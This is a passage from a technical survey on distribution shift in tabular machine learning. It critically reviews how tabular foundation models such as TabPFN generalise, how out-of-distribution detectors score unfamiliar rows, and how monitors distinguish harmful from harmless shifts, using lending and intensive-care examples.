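2. The program runs the causal model once for each row. It picks some of the variables at random as columns and another as the outcome.
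3. The network receives some rows with their outcomes (the context) and other rows without them (the queries).
4. The network predicts the outcomes of the queries, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the errors.

*TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of artificial tables at about 130 million.

The network's parameters stay fixed after pretraining. A lender supplies past loans as the context and new applicants as the queries. The network relates rows to each other through attention, a weighted average over other rows with weights that depend on the rows' contents. In TabPFN, context rows attend to one another but query rows attend only to context rows, as *MultiModalPFN* (2026) explains. A thousand Texan applicants therefore get the same predictions together as they would one at a time, even if all of them have high debt.

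### Where the assumption enters

A PFN approximates what statisticians call the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of context rows, and θ is one process that could have generated them. The formula averages the predictions for the new row under each possible process, giving more weight to processes that are more probable given the context. The prior is the probability of each process before any rows are seen. The pretraining program sets it by drawing some kinds of causal model more often than others.

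In the earlier example, y = 2x for all rows between 0 and 10. Suppose the prior contains only two processes, one in which y keeps rising and one in which it levels off at 25. They fit the context equally well, so their probabilities remain what they were in the prior, say 70% and 30%. At x = 20, the average prediction is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 25 = 35.5

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) that outputs the whole predictive distribution would at least show both possibilities, but the probabilities it assigns to them come from how people designed the synthetic tables it was trained on.

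The formula also uses the same θ for the context and the new row. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) traces this to pretraining, where the context and the queries are independent draws from one process. In the lending table, 60% of high-debt borrowers defaulted. With thousands of these loans as context, a PFN should predict a default probability close to 60% for a high-debt applicant. It would make the same prediction for the auditor's file, where the true rate is 80%, and after the start of the public scheme, when the rate is 20%.

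Under covariate shift, by contrast, p(y|x,θ) stays the same and the formula still holds. But pretraining fitted the network to the formula only on queries that resembled their context. Rows far outside the context's range were rare, so mistakes on them had little influence on the weights.

The network's design also affects predictions for such rows. *TabPFN-3* averages several predictions, each based on a different transformation of the columns. One is a quantile transformation, which replaces a value with its position among the training values, so debts of 300,000 and two million become identical if 300,000 is the training maximum. Other predictions in the average use standard scaling, which keeps the two debts distinct. For classification, the last step is a weighted average of the context rows' outcomes, as in a random forest. An outcome absent from the context therefore gets practically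 no probability, and recognizing it requires a separate detector.

### Nine models on three datasets

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, published in July 2026 by Loza and colleagues, compared four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and three other pretrained models (Mitra, LimiX and TabFM). All ran with default settings on TableShift's splits. The shift gaps in ROC-AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The table combines the number of test rows with the outcome frequencies that Gardner and colleagues published.

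| Dataset | ID test rows | Of these, rows with the rarer outcome | OOD test rows | Shift gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 1,476 | about 43 | 11,466 | Largest |
| Home-equity loans | 278 | about 71 | 6,914 | Intermediate |
| Voting | 4,694 | about 920 | 23,103 | Smallest |

Models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, as with the older models that Gardner and colleagues tested, but ID scores were only a rough guide to choosing among good models. On the home-equity loans, the two versions of TabICL had the highest OOD scores despite middling ID scores, while Mitra's score dropped the most from ID to OOD.

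The gaps are uncertain because so few ID rows had the rarer outcome. By a standard formula, a ROC-AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04 on either the lead or the loan data, so even a gap of 0.060 could be due to chance. Finding gaps in nine models adds little evidence because all nine were tested on the same rows, and repeating the experiment with five random seeds doesn't change those rows. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the gaps. It reports in one passage that every model did worse out of distribution on every dataset, but in another it mentions models that slightly improved.

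Loza and colleagues describe the shift in the loan data as label shift. A pure label shift leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so if the drop on the loans is real, something else must also have changed. The study includes no boosted trees, so it can't show whether pretrained models lose more or less than trees do. TabFM and LimiX are missing from the voting results because of the compute they require.

The study also groups the models by pretraining data and concludes that pretraining on real tables leads to higher scores but not to smaller gaps. Its "real-world" group consists of the four TabPFN versions and TabFM, but at least two of these are misclassified. By the study's own description, TabFM learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and *TabPFN-3* states that its model was pretrained exclusively on synthetic data. The "mixed" group contains only Mitra, which was trained on a mix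 of two kinds of synthetic table. The comparison is therefore no evidence about the value of real data. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), TabDPT's training uses real data, unlike TabPFN's, so TabDPT would have been a better test case, but it was not among the study's nine models.

### Pretraining on tables that change over time

Helli and colleagues pretrained Drift-Resilient TabPFN on artificial tables that change over time, an obvious remedy if the trouble starts with pretraining tables that never change. They divide each table into periods and vary the strength of a few causal links from one period to the next. A second random causal model takes the period as input and determines these changes, so several links can shift together. The context rows come from earlier periods than the query rows.

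Suppose high-debt applicants defaulted at rates of 60%, 50% and 40% in three successive years. A model that ignores the year predicts 50% for the fourth, and a model that copies the latest year predicts 40%. A network that has learned from many drifting tables may continue the trend and predict nearer 30%. It still assumes that the context and the new rows share a pattern of change, though not a fixed process. The artificial tables cover covariate, label and concept shift because the changing links can lie anywhere in relation to the columns and the outcome.

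Helli and colleagues tested the network on 18 datasets, using earlier periods as context and later ones as test rows. They compared it with ordinary TabPFN, boosted trees and several neural networks.

| Datasets | Measure on later periods | Best competing method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 artificial | Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| 8 artificial | ROC-AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real | Accuracy | 71.2% | 73.6% |
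| 10 real | ROC-AUC | 0.820 | 0.822 |

Over all 18 datasets, ROC-AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.832, but nearly all of this gain came from the artificial datasets. These are toy problems, such as two crescents of points that rotate over time, so they suit a method that extends trends. On the real datasets, the gain was 0.002, well within the confidence interval of about ±0.01. The evidence for the method on real data is its higher accuracy and better probabilities. Its expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was 0.062, compared with 0.083 for the best competitor. On new rows from the training periods, the method did slightly worse than ordinary TabPFN.

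Ordinary TabPFN was the best competitor by ROC-AUC on the real datasets, scoring 0.820 to CatBoost's 0.796. This suggests that even a PFN pretrained without drift can outperform boosted trees on small tables with drift, though the comparison covers only ten datasets.

### A re-test on other kinds of shift

Nguyen and colleagues tried Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets. Their paper is mainly about CALD, a monitor for harmful shifts, and they wanted to know whether an adapted model would make such a monitor unnecessary. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables:

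| Table | Ordinary TabPFN, source to target accuracy | Drift-Resilient TabPFN, source to target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 82.0% to 91.4% | 80.0% to 91.2% |
| Hospital readmission, diabetes | 88.6% to 90.9% | 88.6% to 90.9% |
| Credit card default | 84.7% to 81.9% | 84.2% to 81.5% |
| Income (American Community Survey) | 79.9% to 76.8% | 80.0% to 76.6% |
| Bank marketing | 90.2% to 85.9% | 90.1% to 85.9% |
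| Heart disease | 82.4% to 66.8% | 81.8% to 65.6% |
| Forest cover | 90.4% to 6.9% | 77.7% to 10.6% |

The other seven datasets consist of images or texts that other networks had converted into columns of numbers. Across all of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, Drift-Resilient TabPFN was on average 1.4 points less accurate on the target than ordinary TabPFN. They count a shift as harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and every shift that harmed ordinary TabPFN by this measure also harmed Drift-Resilient TabPFN.

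The average combines clearly different results for tables and images. On the seven tables, target accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, but without the forest cover table it would have fallen by 0.3. The large losses were all on images, such as 8.0 points on a set of photographs and drawings. The number of columns may partly explain these losses. The converted images have 512 or 768 columns, while the original TabPFN, which Helli and colleagues adapted, was designed for at most 100.

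The forest cover results show that a smaller shift gap isn't always an improvement. The models were trained on data from land between 2,000 and 2,500 metres and tested above 3,000 metres, where the forest has a different mix of trees. Both were too inaccurate to be useful at the higher elevation. Adaptation shrank the gap from 83.5 to 67.1 points, mainly by making the model almost 13 points less accurate on the lower land.

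These datasets are a poor test of the original claim, which was about gradual change over time. The bank table is split by date, but at a sudden change, the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Other tables split people by sex, education or state. In the Adult data, for example, the source contains only men and the target only women, so the context holds no earlier change that the network could extend. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the method's design. Pretraining on one family of shifts gives little protection against others, and a user often can't tell beforehand which family a new population's shift will belong to.

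### Does causal pretraining prevent shortcuts?

Because TabPFN's artificial tables come from causal models, the network might rely on causes and ignore accidental correlations. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, January 2026) tested this by adding an artificial column to four tables. In the training rows, the column's values centred on 1 for cases with a positive outcome and on 0 for the rest. In the test rows, the values for positive cases centred on −1 instead, which reversed the column's correlation with the outcome.

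| Table | TabPFN | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 68% | 54% | 49% |
| Bank customers | 97% | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| Law students | 21% | 56% | 23% | 19% |
| Income (Adult) | 75% | 77% | 74% | 74% |

The paper's conclusion that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations fits only the heart and bank data. On the law student data, TabPFN was right in about one case in five, far less often than the random forest. The reversal affects only positive cases, so it lowers accuracy most where positive outcomes are common, as they presumably are among these students. In the Adult data, about three quarters of people have low incomes, and every model was about as accurate as predicting a low income for everyone.

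TabPFN probably could not have avoided this. Nothing in the context indicates that the extra column's correlation will reverse, and a good model should use the correlation while it lasts. TabPFN may have done well on the heart and bank data because it was already 96% and 99% accurate there using only the genuine columns, which left little for the extra one to add.

In a second experiment, Liu, Khalil and Goel made the training sample unrepresentative by removing 70% of certain subgroups, such as women with long working hours in the Adult data. They call this covariate shift, although the removal also depended on outcomes and so could change p(y|x). With 500 training rows, TabPFN's accuracy on the Adult data was 81%, compared with 86% for a representative sample of the same size. The random forest had the same two scores. On the law data, accuracy fell by one point for TabPFN and three for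 the random forest. Liu, Khalil and Goel claim that TabPFN beat the other models by 2% to 10% across the datasets, but their results show a lead that large only on the heart and bank data.

The heart results need particular caution because the paper gives the size of that table as 303 rows, yet each training sample in the second experiment has 500. Either the stated size is wrong or some patients appear more than once. If copies of the same patient were in both training and test rows, the accuracy would be too high. TabPFN's 97% in that experiment looks high next to the 82% that Nguyen and colleagues measured on familiar heart patients.

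### Shift in the developers' own tests

The May 2026 report on TabPFN-3 has no section on distribution shift, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, includes relevant tests. It gives results on BeyondArena, the benchmark from *Beyond IID*, which has grouped and temporal splits. The comparison also includes TabICLv2, the newer version of TabICL.

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on the benchmark overall, but tuned ensembles of multilayer perceptrons did best on the grouped and temporal splits. Prior Labs point out that the temporal datasets, and to a lesser extent the grouped ones, also tend to be large, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of distribution shift from the effect of size. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on both kinds of split. This improves on the earlier results in *Beyond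 IID*, where pretrained models trailed on grouped data.

The company ran these tests on its own product, and its procedure for grouped data differs slightly from the benchmark's. On some grouped datasets, it gave the TabPFN models a column that identifies the group. It had also tuned the artificial pretraining tables for grouped data, among other things. The published scores are Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. They show which model to prefer at a new hospital, but a model could win every comparison there and still be far less accurate than it was at the original hospital.

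## Detecting unfamiliar rows

Models return predictions even for rows unlike their training data, so users need a separate check to find those rows. An OOD detector for single rows consists of a score s(x), which should be higher for less familiar rows, and a threshold λ. It flags a row if s(x) ≥ λ.

Users seldom have examples of the OOD rows they will meet, so they usually set the threshold λ using ID rows held out of training. If 5% of these rows score above λ, about 5% of future ID rows will too, and each of those is a false alarm. The share of OOD rows the detector will catch is harder to predict, because it depends on what those rows look like.

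Researchers often compare detectors by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a random OOD row gets a higher score than a random ID row. A detector with a ROC-AUC below 0.5 tends to rank OOD rows as more familiar than ID rows.

### Scores that use the predictor

The simplest score comes from the classifier's highest class probability. If pₖ(x) is the predicted probability of class k, the score is

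s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

A model's confidence is expected to be lower on unfamiliar rows, but it may also be low because the outcome is hard to predict. If 60% of high-debt borrowers default, a good model predicts default with only 60% confidence for each of them, even after training on thousands of such borrowers.

The energy score uses the numbers zₖ that a neural network computes for each class before applying softmax:

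s(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If the network outputs 5 and 3 for one row and 1 and −1 for another, both rows get a highest probability of 88%, because the outputs differ by 2 in each case. Their energies are −5.1 and −1.1, so the second row counts as less familiar. This works if the network's outputs tend to be larger for familiar rows. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, because adding the same amount to every output zₖ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

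Another option is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. Mutual information does this by subtracting the average entropy of the models' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. (Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely.) If two models both predict a 50% chance of default, the score is zero because their predictions match, even though the outcome is uncertain. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.53 bits. This approach can fail because models trained on the same rows may all extrapolate in the same way.

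### Scores that use only the inputs

Other scores ignore the predictor and ask how close a row is to the training rows. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlations between columns into account. Its square is

s(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ holds the column averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training rows. For two columns with correlation ρ, and values a and b in standard deviations from the average, this becomes

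(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between debt and income is 0.8 in a lender's table, because richer people get larger loans:

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large debt, high income | 1.5 | 1.5 | (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5 |
| Large debt, low income | 1.5 | −1.5 | (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5 |

A range check would pass both applicants because each of their values is ordinary on its own, with 13% of normally distributed values at least this far from the average. But if the two columns are jointly normal, 29% of rows have a squared Mahalanobis distance above one applicant's 2.5, and only about one in 77,000 has one above the other's 22.5.

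The Mahalanobis distance treats the training rows as a single cloud around their average. If past applicants form two separate groups, the average may lie in the empty space between them, and a row at that average would have a distance of zero. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by using the distance from x to its k-th nearest training row, or the average distance to the nearest k.

Density models estimate the distribution of the inputs, p(x), and use −log p(x) as the score. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), for example, fits a normal distribution that varies mostly along a few directions. Similarly, an autoencoder network compresses each row and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar rows.

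Users can also measure distances between a network's internal values instead of between the original columns, which makes the score depend on the predictor too. None of these scores can detect a pure concept shift, because they don't use the new rows' outcomes.

### Why distance is hard to define on tables

Tables mix numbers with categories, and there is no natural way to compare distances in one with distances in the other. Suppose 1% of borrowers are fishermen, and the lender codes this as a yes/no column. After standardisation, every fisherman is about ten standard deviations above the column's average, so a fairly common job looks like an extreme value. Without standardisation, being a fisherman may hardly affect a row's distance from other rows.

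*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) doubts that a strict distance between patients is possible. Patients' records cover different lengths of time and contain different measurements, and one odd heart-rate reading may matter less than an unexpected drug.

Missing values can make a strange row look typical. If a lender fills every gap with the column's average, a blank loan application has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible score. Adding columns that mark which values are missing would help detect such rows.

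Irrelevant columns make an extreme value harder to detect from a row's distance. With two independent, normally distributed columns, a threshold of 6 on the squared distance flags 5% of ordinary rows. A row with one value four standard deviations from the average has a squared distance of about 17, which is above the threshold. With 100 such columns, the threshold rises to 124, and a row with the same extreme value falls below it, at about 115.

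Lindenmeyer and colleagues tested two detectors on altered records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They replaced some or all of a patient's values with random numbers or with real values from other patients. One detector measured disagreement among eight networks. The other, SNGP, used networks whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The threshold was low enough to flag 30% of unaltered patients.

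| Detector | Missed patients, random numbers | Missed patients, values from others |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| SNGP | 0.6% | 22.3% |

Values taken from other patients are individually realistic, so only their combination can look wrong, as with the applicant who had a large debt and a low income. Some of the misses are reasonable, though, because swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes a patient's record.

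### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's uncertainty can identify patients unlike those in its training data. They trained neural networks and a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The data came from about 21,000 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,000 in eICU, which covers many American hospitals. Each row had 588 columns that summarised 14 measurements, such as blood pressure. The researchers compared uncertainty scores, based on a model's confidence or on disagreement between predictions, with two scores computed from the inputs, one using probabilistic PCA and the other an autoencoder.

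One test multiplied a random column by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Detection should get easier as the factor grows, but for most of the predictor-based scores, ROC-AUC fell far below 0.5. This fits the theorem that ReLU networks become more confident far from their training data. The input-based scores did well, as did two less common types of neural network. One of these networks predicted poorly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.61 to 0.63 for predicting deaths, so its uncertainty may simply reflect a bad fit.

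In another test, Ulmer and colleagues left a group of patients out of training, such as women, people with epilepsy or planned admissions, and checked whether the scores could identify that group. All the methods, including the two based on inputs, failed on every group except newborns.

A better detector might not have helped much, because many of these groups overlap with the other patients. To check that the groups differed, Ulmer and colleagues counted the columns with statistically significant differences, but with thousands of patients, even tiny differences can be significant. For example, if two groups of 1,000 patients have average blood pressures 0.2 standard deviations apart, the difference is highly significant, but the best possible detector based on this column would have a ROC-AUC of only 0.56.

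Failing to detect such a group can still be dangerous. When emergency admissions were left out of training, the scores detected them barely better than chance, and the network predicted their deaths with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.85 for a network trained on all kinds of patients. Part of this drop may come from the smaller training set, since emergency admissions made up 87% of patients.

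*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is a larger comparison of seven input-based detectors and 17 that use a predictor. It used data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. "Far" OOD patients came from the other database, and "near" ones from a different group in the same database. The table shows the ROC-AUC of six detectors. The last four use a ResNet, a type of neural network.

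| Score | Far, trained on eICU | Far, trained on MIMIC-IV | Near, other care units (MIMIC-IV) | Near, younger patients (eICU) | One column × 1,000 (eICU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.967 | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.513 | 0.897 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a row's local density with its neighbours') | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.495 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis, internal values | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.516 | 0.913 |
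| Nearest neighbour, internal values | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.879 |
| Energy | 0.644 | 0.385 | 0.665 | 0.468 | 0.185 |
| Highest class probability | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.471 | 0.168 |

Whether a score measures distance matters more here than whether it uses the predictor. The Mahalanobis distance on the network's internal values matched the best input-based scores, while energy and class probability often did worse than guessing. For models trained on MIMIC-IV, the highest class probability had a ROC-AUC of 0.661 on far patients with a transformer, compared with 0.195 with a ResNet, but this was still far below the distance-based scores.

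Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting far patients is almost solved and that detecting near patients remains difficult. The first conclusion may be too optimistic. Both databases contain adults in American intensive care, so a ROC-AUC above 0.99 is probably due in part to how hospitals keep records. Each row, for instance, includes the number of times staff took a measurement. The researchers also removed patients with missing values, which makes the task easier than it would be in a hospital. Even if a detector recognises patients from the other database, that is weak evidence that a model will be inaccurate on them, because the networks of Ulmer and colleagues predicted deaths there with a ROC-AUC of 0.87.

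Testing a detector requires OOD rows that were chosen without it. Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, instead ran detectors on ten ordinary tables, set the thresholds by eye, and called the flagged rows OOD. On the Adult income data, a simple model's accuracy was 78% on an ordinary test set and 27% on the flagged rows. They take such drops as confirmation that the rows are OOD. But scores based on a classifier's outputs can also flag familiar rows that are hard to classify, so the drop doesn't show that the flagged rows came from a different distribution.

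### Using only the columns that matter

Leaving out columns that aren't needed for prediction can reduce dilution. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) does this with OutPro, a method that starts from a random forest. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "debt above 20,000 and less than two years in the job". OutPro removes one condition at a time and checks how much the outcomes of the matching training rows change. If removing conditions on debt changes the outcomes a lot, debt gets a large weight. Columns with little effect drop out of the score.

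For a new row x, OutPro takes the rules that x satisfies, again drops one condition at a time, and counts how often each training row satisfies the loosened rules. The training rows that match often, and for many different dropped columns, become the reference rows for x. By default, they are about a tenth of the training set. One version of the score is

s(x) = (1/K) Σ_z Σⱼ wⱼ |xⱼ − zⱼ|

where z runs over the K reference rows, j runs over the selected columns, and wⱼ is the weight of column j.

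Lu and Ishwaran tested OutPro on 61 regression tables with 10 to 124 columns, using three kinds of artificial shift. OutPro ranked best on unusual combinations of values and on values outside the training range. Older methods, including the local outlier factor and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, did better when the shift only made values near the ends of the observed range more common.

The test favours OutPro because Lu and Ishwaran put every shift in the 10% of columns most useful for prediction. They also compared five variants of the method. Full OutPro had an average rank of 1.8, compared with 2.3 for a nearest-neighbour score on the selected and weighted columns and 4.2 for a nearest-neighbour score on all columns. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing and weighting the columns. On unusual combinations, the simpler nearest-neighbour score with selected columns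 beat full OutPro.

A column that is useless for prediction in the source data can matter in the target data. If all of a lender's past customers live in Ohio, the forest never splits on state, so OutPro ignores that column and can't flag an applicant for living in Texas. The lender would still need a separate check for new categories.

### New sellers and new classes

Some detectors aim only to find rows whose true class is absent from the training data. For example, an online marketplace may use a model to sort listings into product categories. The detector should pass a new seller's listing if its category has labelled examples and flag any listing whose category has none. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found that detectors based on tabular foundation models confuse these two cases.

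In a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar groups, 0.51 for known classes from new groups, and 0.76 for an unknown class. A detector that flags low confidence would therefore tend to flag known classes from new groups before the unknown class. Its ROC-AUC was 0.18, compared with 0.87 for a distance computed from the original columns. However, distances also tend to flag rows from new groups, whatever their class.

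Wu and colleagues' method, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), estimates how rows from new groups normally score:

1. Remove some groups from the context and score their rows using the remaining context. Repeat this until every row has such a score.
2. For a new row, compute the model's confidence and three distances. These are the distance to the nearest context rows in all columns, the same distance in the directions that best separate the classes, and a Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal values.
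3. Compare each result with its distribution from step 1, so that a typical row from a new group gets a value near zero.
4. Combine the three distances into one value, v, giving less weight to distances that consistently rank new groups as more or less familiar than old ones.

The final score is

s(x) = (v + a·u) / (1 + a)

where u is the calibrated confidence score, which is higher when the model is less confident, and a is the share of rows in step 1 that the model predicted with more than 90% confidence. If the model is rarely confident about new groups, its confidence has little influence.

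Wu and colleagues tested 17 detectors on 14 tabular datasets. In each dataset, they treated the smallest class with at least 30 rows as the unknown class. The table gives the average ROC-AUC of six detectors, with TabPFN as the predictor.

| Detector | Test rows from new groups | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| Energy | 0.580 | 0.677 |
| Mahalanobis, original columns | 0.712 | 0.738 |
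| Mahalanobis, internal values | 0.736 | 0.856 |
| Nearest neighbours, original columns | 0.742 | 0.786 |
| CCD | 0.818 | 0.865 |

Random splits flatter all six, and they flatter the Mahalanobis distance on internal values most.

CCD had the highest average of the 17, but its lead over TabPFN's own outlier score, which averaged 0.749, was not statistically significant. Results also depend on which class is unknown. When Wu and colleagues treated the second-smallest class as unknown instead, CCD's average fell to 0.689, and a tuned nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.641.

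CCD doesn't address the problem in the intensive-care studies, where patients either die or survive, so no new class can appear. CCD is also designed to accept rows from new hospitals or sellers, even though the predictor may be less accurate on them.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if OOD rows are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loan applications are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the rest:

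| | OOD | ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are right. In general, if a share π of rows is OOD, the detector catches a share t of them, and it flags a share f of ID rows, the share of alarms that are right is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the detector could flag only about 0.8% of ordinary applications.

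Benchmarks can hide this problem because they often contain a much larger share of OOD rows than a user would meet. For instance, Lu and Ishwaran created one artificial anomaly for every ordinary test row. With 5,000 rows of each kind, the detector in the example would raise 4,250 alarms, and 94% of them would be right.

The thresholds in Lindenmeyer and colleagues' hospital experiment would be far too low if OOD rows were rare. SNGP flagged 78% of the patients who had been given values from other patients, but also 30% of unaltered patients. If 100 of 10,000 patients had altered values, it would flag about 3,050 patients, and fewer than 3% of those flags would be correct. On Wu and colleagues' tables, a threshold that catches 95% of rows from unknown classes makes CCD flag about half of the other rows. If one row in 100 came from an unknown class, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

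## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

New rows can differ greatly from the training data without making a model less accurate. For example, TabPFN's accuracy on the Adult dataset rose when it moved from data on men to data on women. A lender deciding when to stop using a model needs to detect falling accuracy, not just unfamiliar inputs, usually before it knows which borrowers defaulted.

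The two are easy to compare if p(y|x) stays the same and the inputs fully determine the outcome. The model is then either right or wrong about each possible x. Let M be the set of inputs it gets wrong, p(M) the share of source rows in M, and q(M) the share of target rows in M. By a formula that Nguyen and colleagues derive in their paper on the CALD monitor,

loss of accuracy = q(M) − p(M)

Suppose a lender's model is right about every employee and every self-employed applicant, but wrong about every pensioner. The lender opens two branches:

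| Population | Employees | Self-employed | Pensioners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Market town | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Seaside town | 50% | 35% | 15% | 85% |

A batch of 100 applicants from the market town contains about 10 employees instead of 50. Any reasonable test on the inputs would detect this shift, although accuracy hasn't changed. A batch from the seaside town contains about 15 pensioners instead of 10. Since 7% of batches from the source also have 15 or more pensioners, this harmful shift is much harder to detect than the harmless one.

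When outcomes are partly random, the harm from a shift can be calculated from each group's error rate. In the covariate shift from the lending example, 30% of all rows moved from the low-debt group, where the error rate is 10%, to the high-debt group, where it is 40%. The overall error rate therefore rises by 30% of the 30-point difference, or 9 points.

If every kind of target row also occurs in the source, the lender could estimate the loss without any new outcomes by weighting the known error rate for each kind of row by its share of the target. With dozens of columns, those shares are hard to estimate, so most monitors use other signals.

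### Tests on the inputs

The detectors in the previous section score single rows. A batch test compares a batch of new rows with source rows, so it can detect changed proportions even if each row looks ordinary. The user chooses a statistic that tends to be larger for shifted batches and sets the threshold using source batches of the same size. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a lender that tests one batch a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

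The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one column at a time. For each value, it calculates the share of rows in each batch that are at or below that value. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of source applicants and 50% of new applicants owe 10,000 or less, the statistic is at least 0.2. Testing 20 independent columns at the 5% level gives at least one false alarm 64% of the time, so the user needs a stricter level for each column. Separate tests also miss changes in how columns are correlated.

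Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the columns together. It needs a function k that is high for similar pairs of rows:

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between them

The result is large when rows resemble others in their own batch more than rows in the other batch. In the deep-kernel version, a neural network learns the kernel k from the data.

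A classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell source rows from new ones, much like the one Cai and colleagues used to weight rows. If the two populations are the same, the classifier will be right about half the time on rows held out from training. With 50 held-out rows, half from each population, it must classify at least 32 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

All these tests are designed to detect changes in the inputs, whatever their effect on accuracy. With enough rows, MMD and the classifier test would flag both of the lender's new branches.

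### Tests on predictions and explanations

Testing the model's outputs for shift avoids some alarms about harmless shifts, because a change in a column the model doesn't use doesn't affect its predictions. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, describe one such method, black box shift detection (BBSD), which runs Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the predicted class probabilities. They point out that different input distributions can produce the same outputs, so the method can't detect every shift.

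Some of the missed shifts are harmful. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of default for both shopkeepers and farmers. That is correct for the shopkeepers, but 60% of the farmers default. If farmers replace shopkeepers in 20% of the rows, accuracy falls by 6 points but the distribution of predictions doesn't change.

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, compare explanations of predictions instead. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the columns. For a linear model with independent columns, the Shapley value of column j is

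aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

where aⱼ is the column's weight and μⱼ its average. A column that the model ignores has a value of zero for every row, so a shift in that column can't trigger an alarm.

In one experiment, two columns were uncorrelated in the source and had a correlation of 0.2 in the target, while each column's own distribution stayed the same. Boosted trees learned to predict an outcome equal to the product of the two columns plus noise. With 50,000 rows from each population, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two columns found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the model's Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

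This is a weak comparison, because tests on single columns can't detect a changed correlation, however many rows they use. Calculating the correlation would have revealed the change, which is about 45 standard errors. A test on the predictions would almost certainly have worked too, since the average outcome rises from 0 to 0.2. Mougan and colleagues conclude that explanations can be a better indicator of falling performance than inputs or predictions, but they report no accuracy for any of their models.

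### Making a model disagree with itself

Detectron, a method by Ginsberg and colleagues, checks how firmly the training data determine a model's predictions on a new batch. It trains a second model of the same kind to fit the training rows and, where possible, predict the opposite of what the original model predicts on the new batch.

Suppose the largest debt in a lender's training data is 300,000, and a decision tree predicts default for everyone who owes more than 280,000. A second tree can add a split at 300,000 and predict repayment above it without making any more errors on the training data. The two trees then give opposite predictions for new applicants who owe two million. If the new applicants owe 20,000 instead, like thousands of past borrowers, the second tree can't give different predictions from the first without misclassifying many of those borrowers.

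The training objective gives priority to the known outcomes. With N rows in the new batch, disagreeing on one of them counts 1/(N + 1) as much as fitting one training row, so even disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one training row. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model to disagree with the original on the new batch. For yes/no outcomes, this means adding the batch to the training table with the original predictions reversed.
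2. Remove the rows on which it disagrees, and train another model on the remaining ones. Continue until there are five models or no rows are left.
3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one model disagreed with the original.
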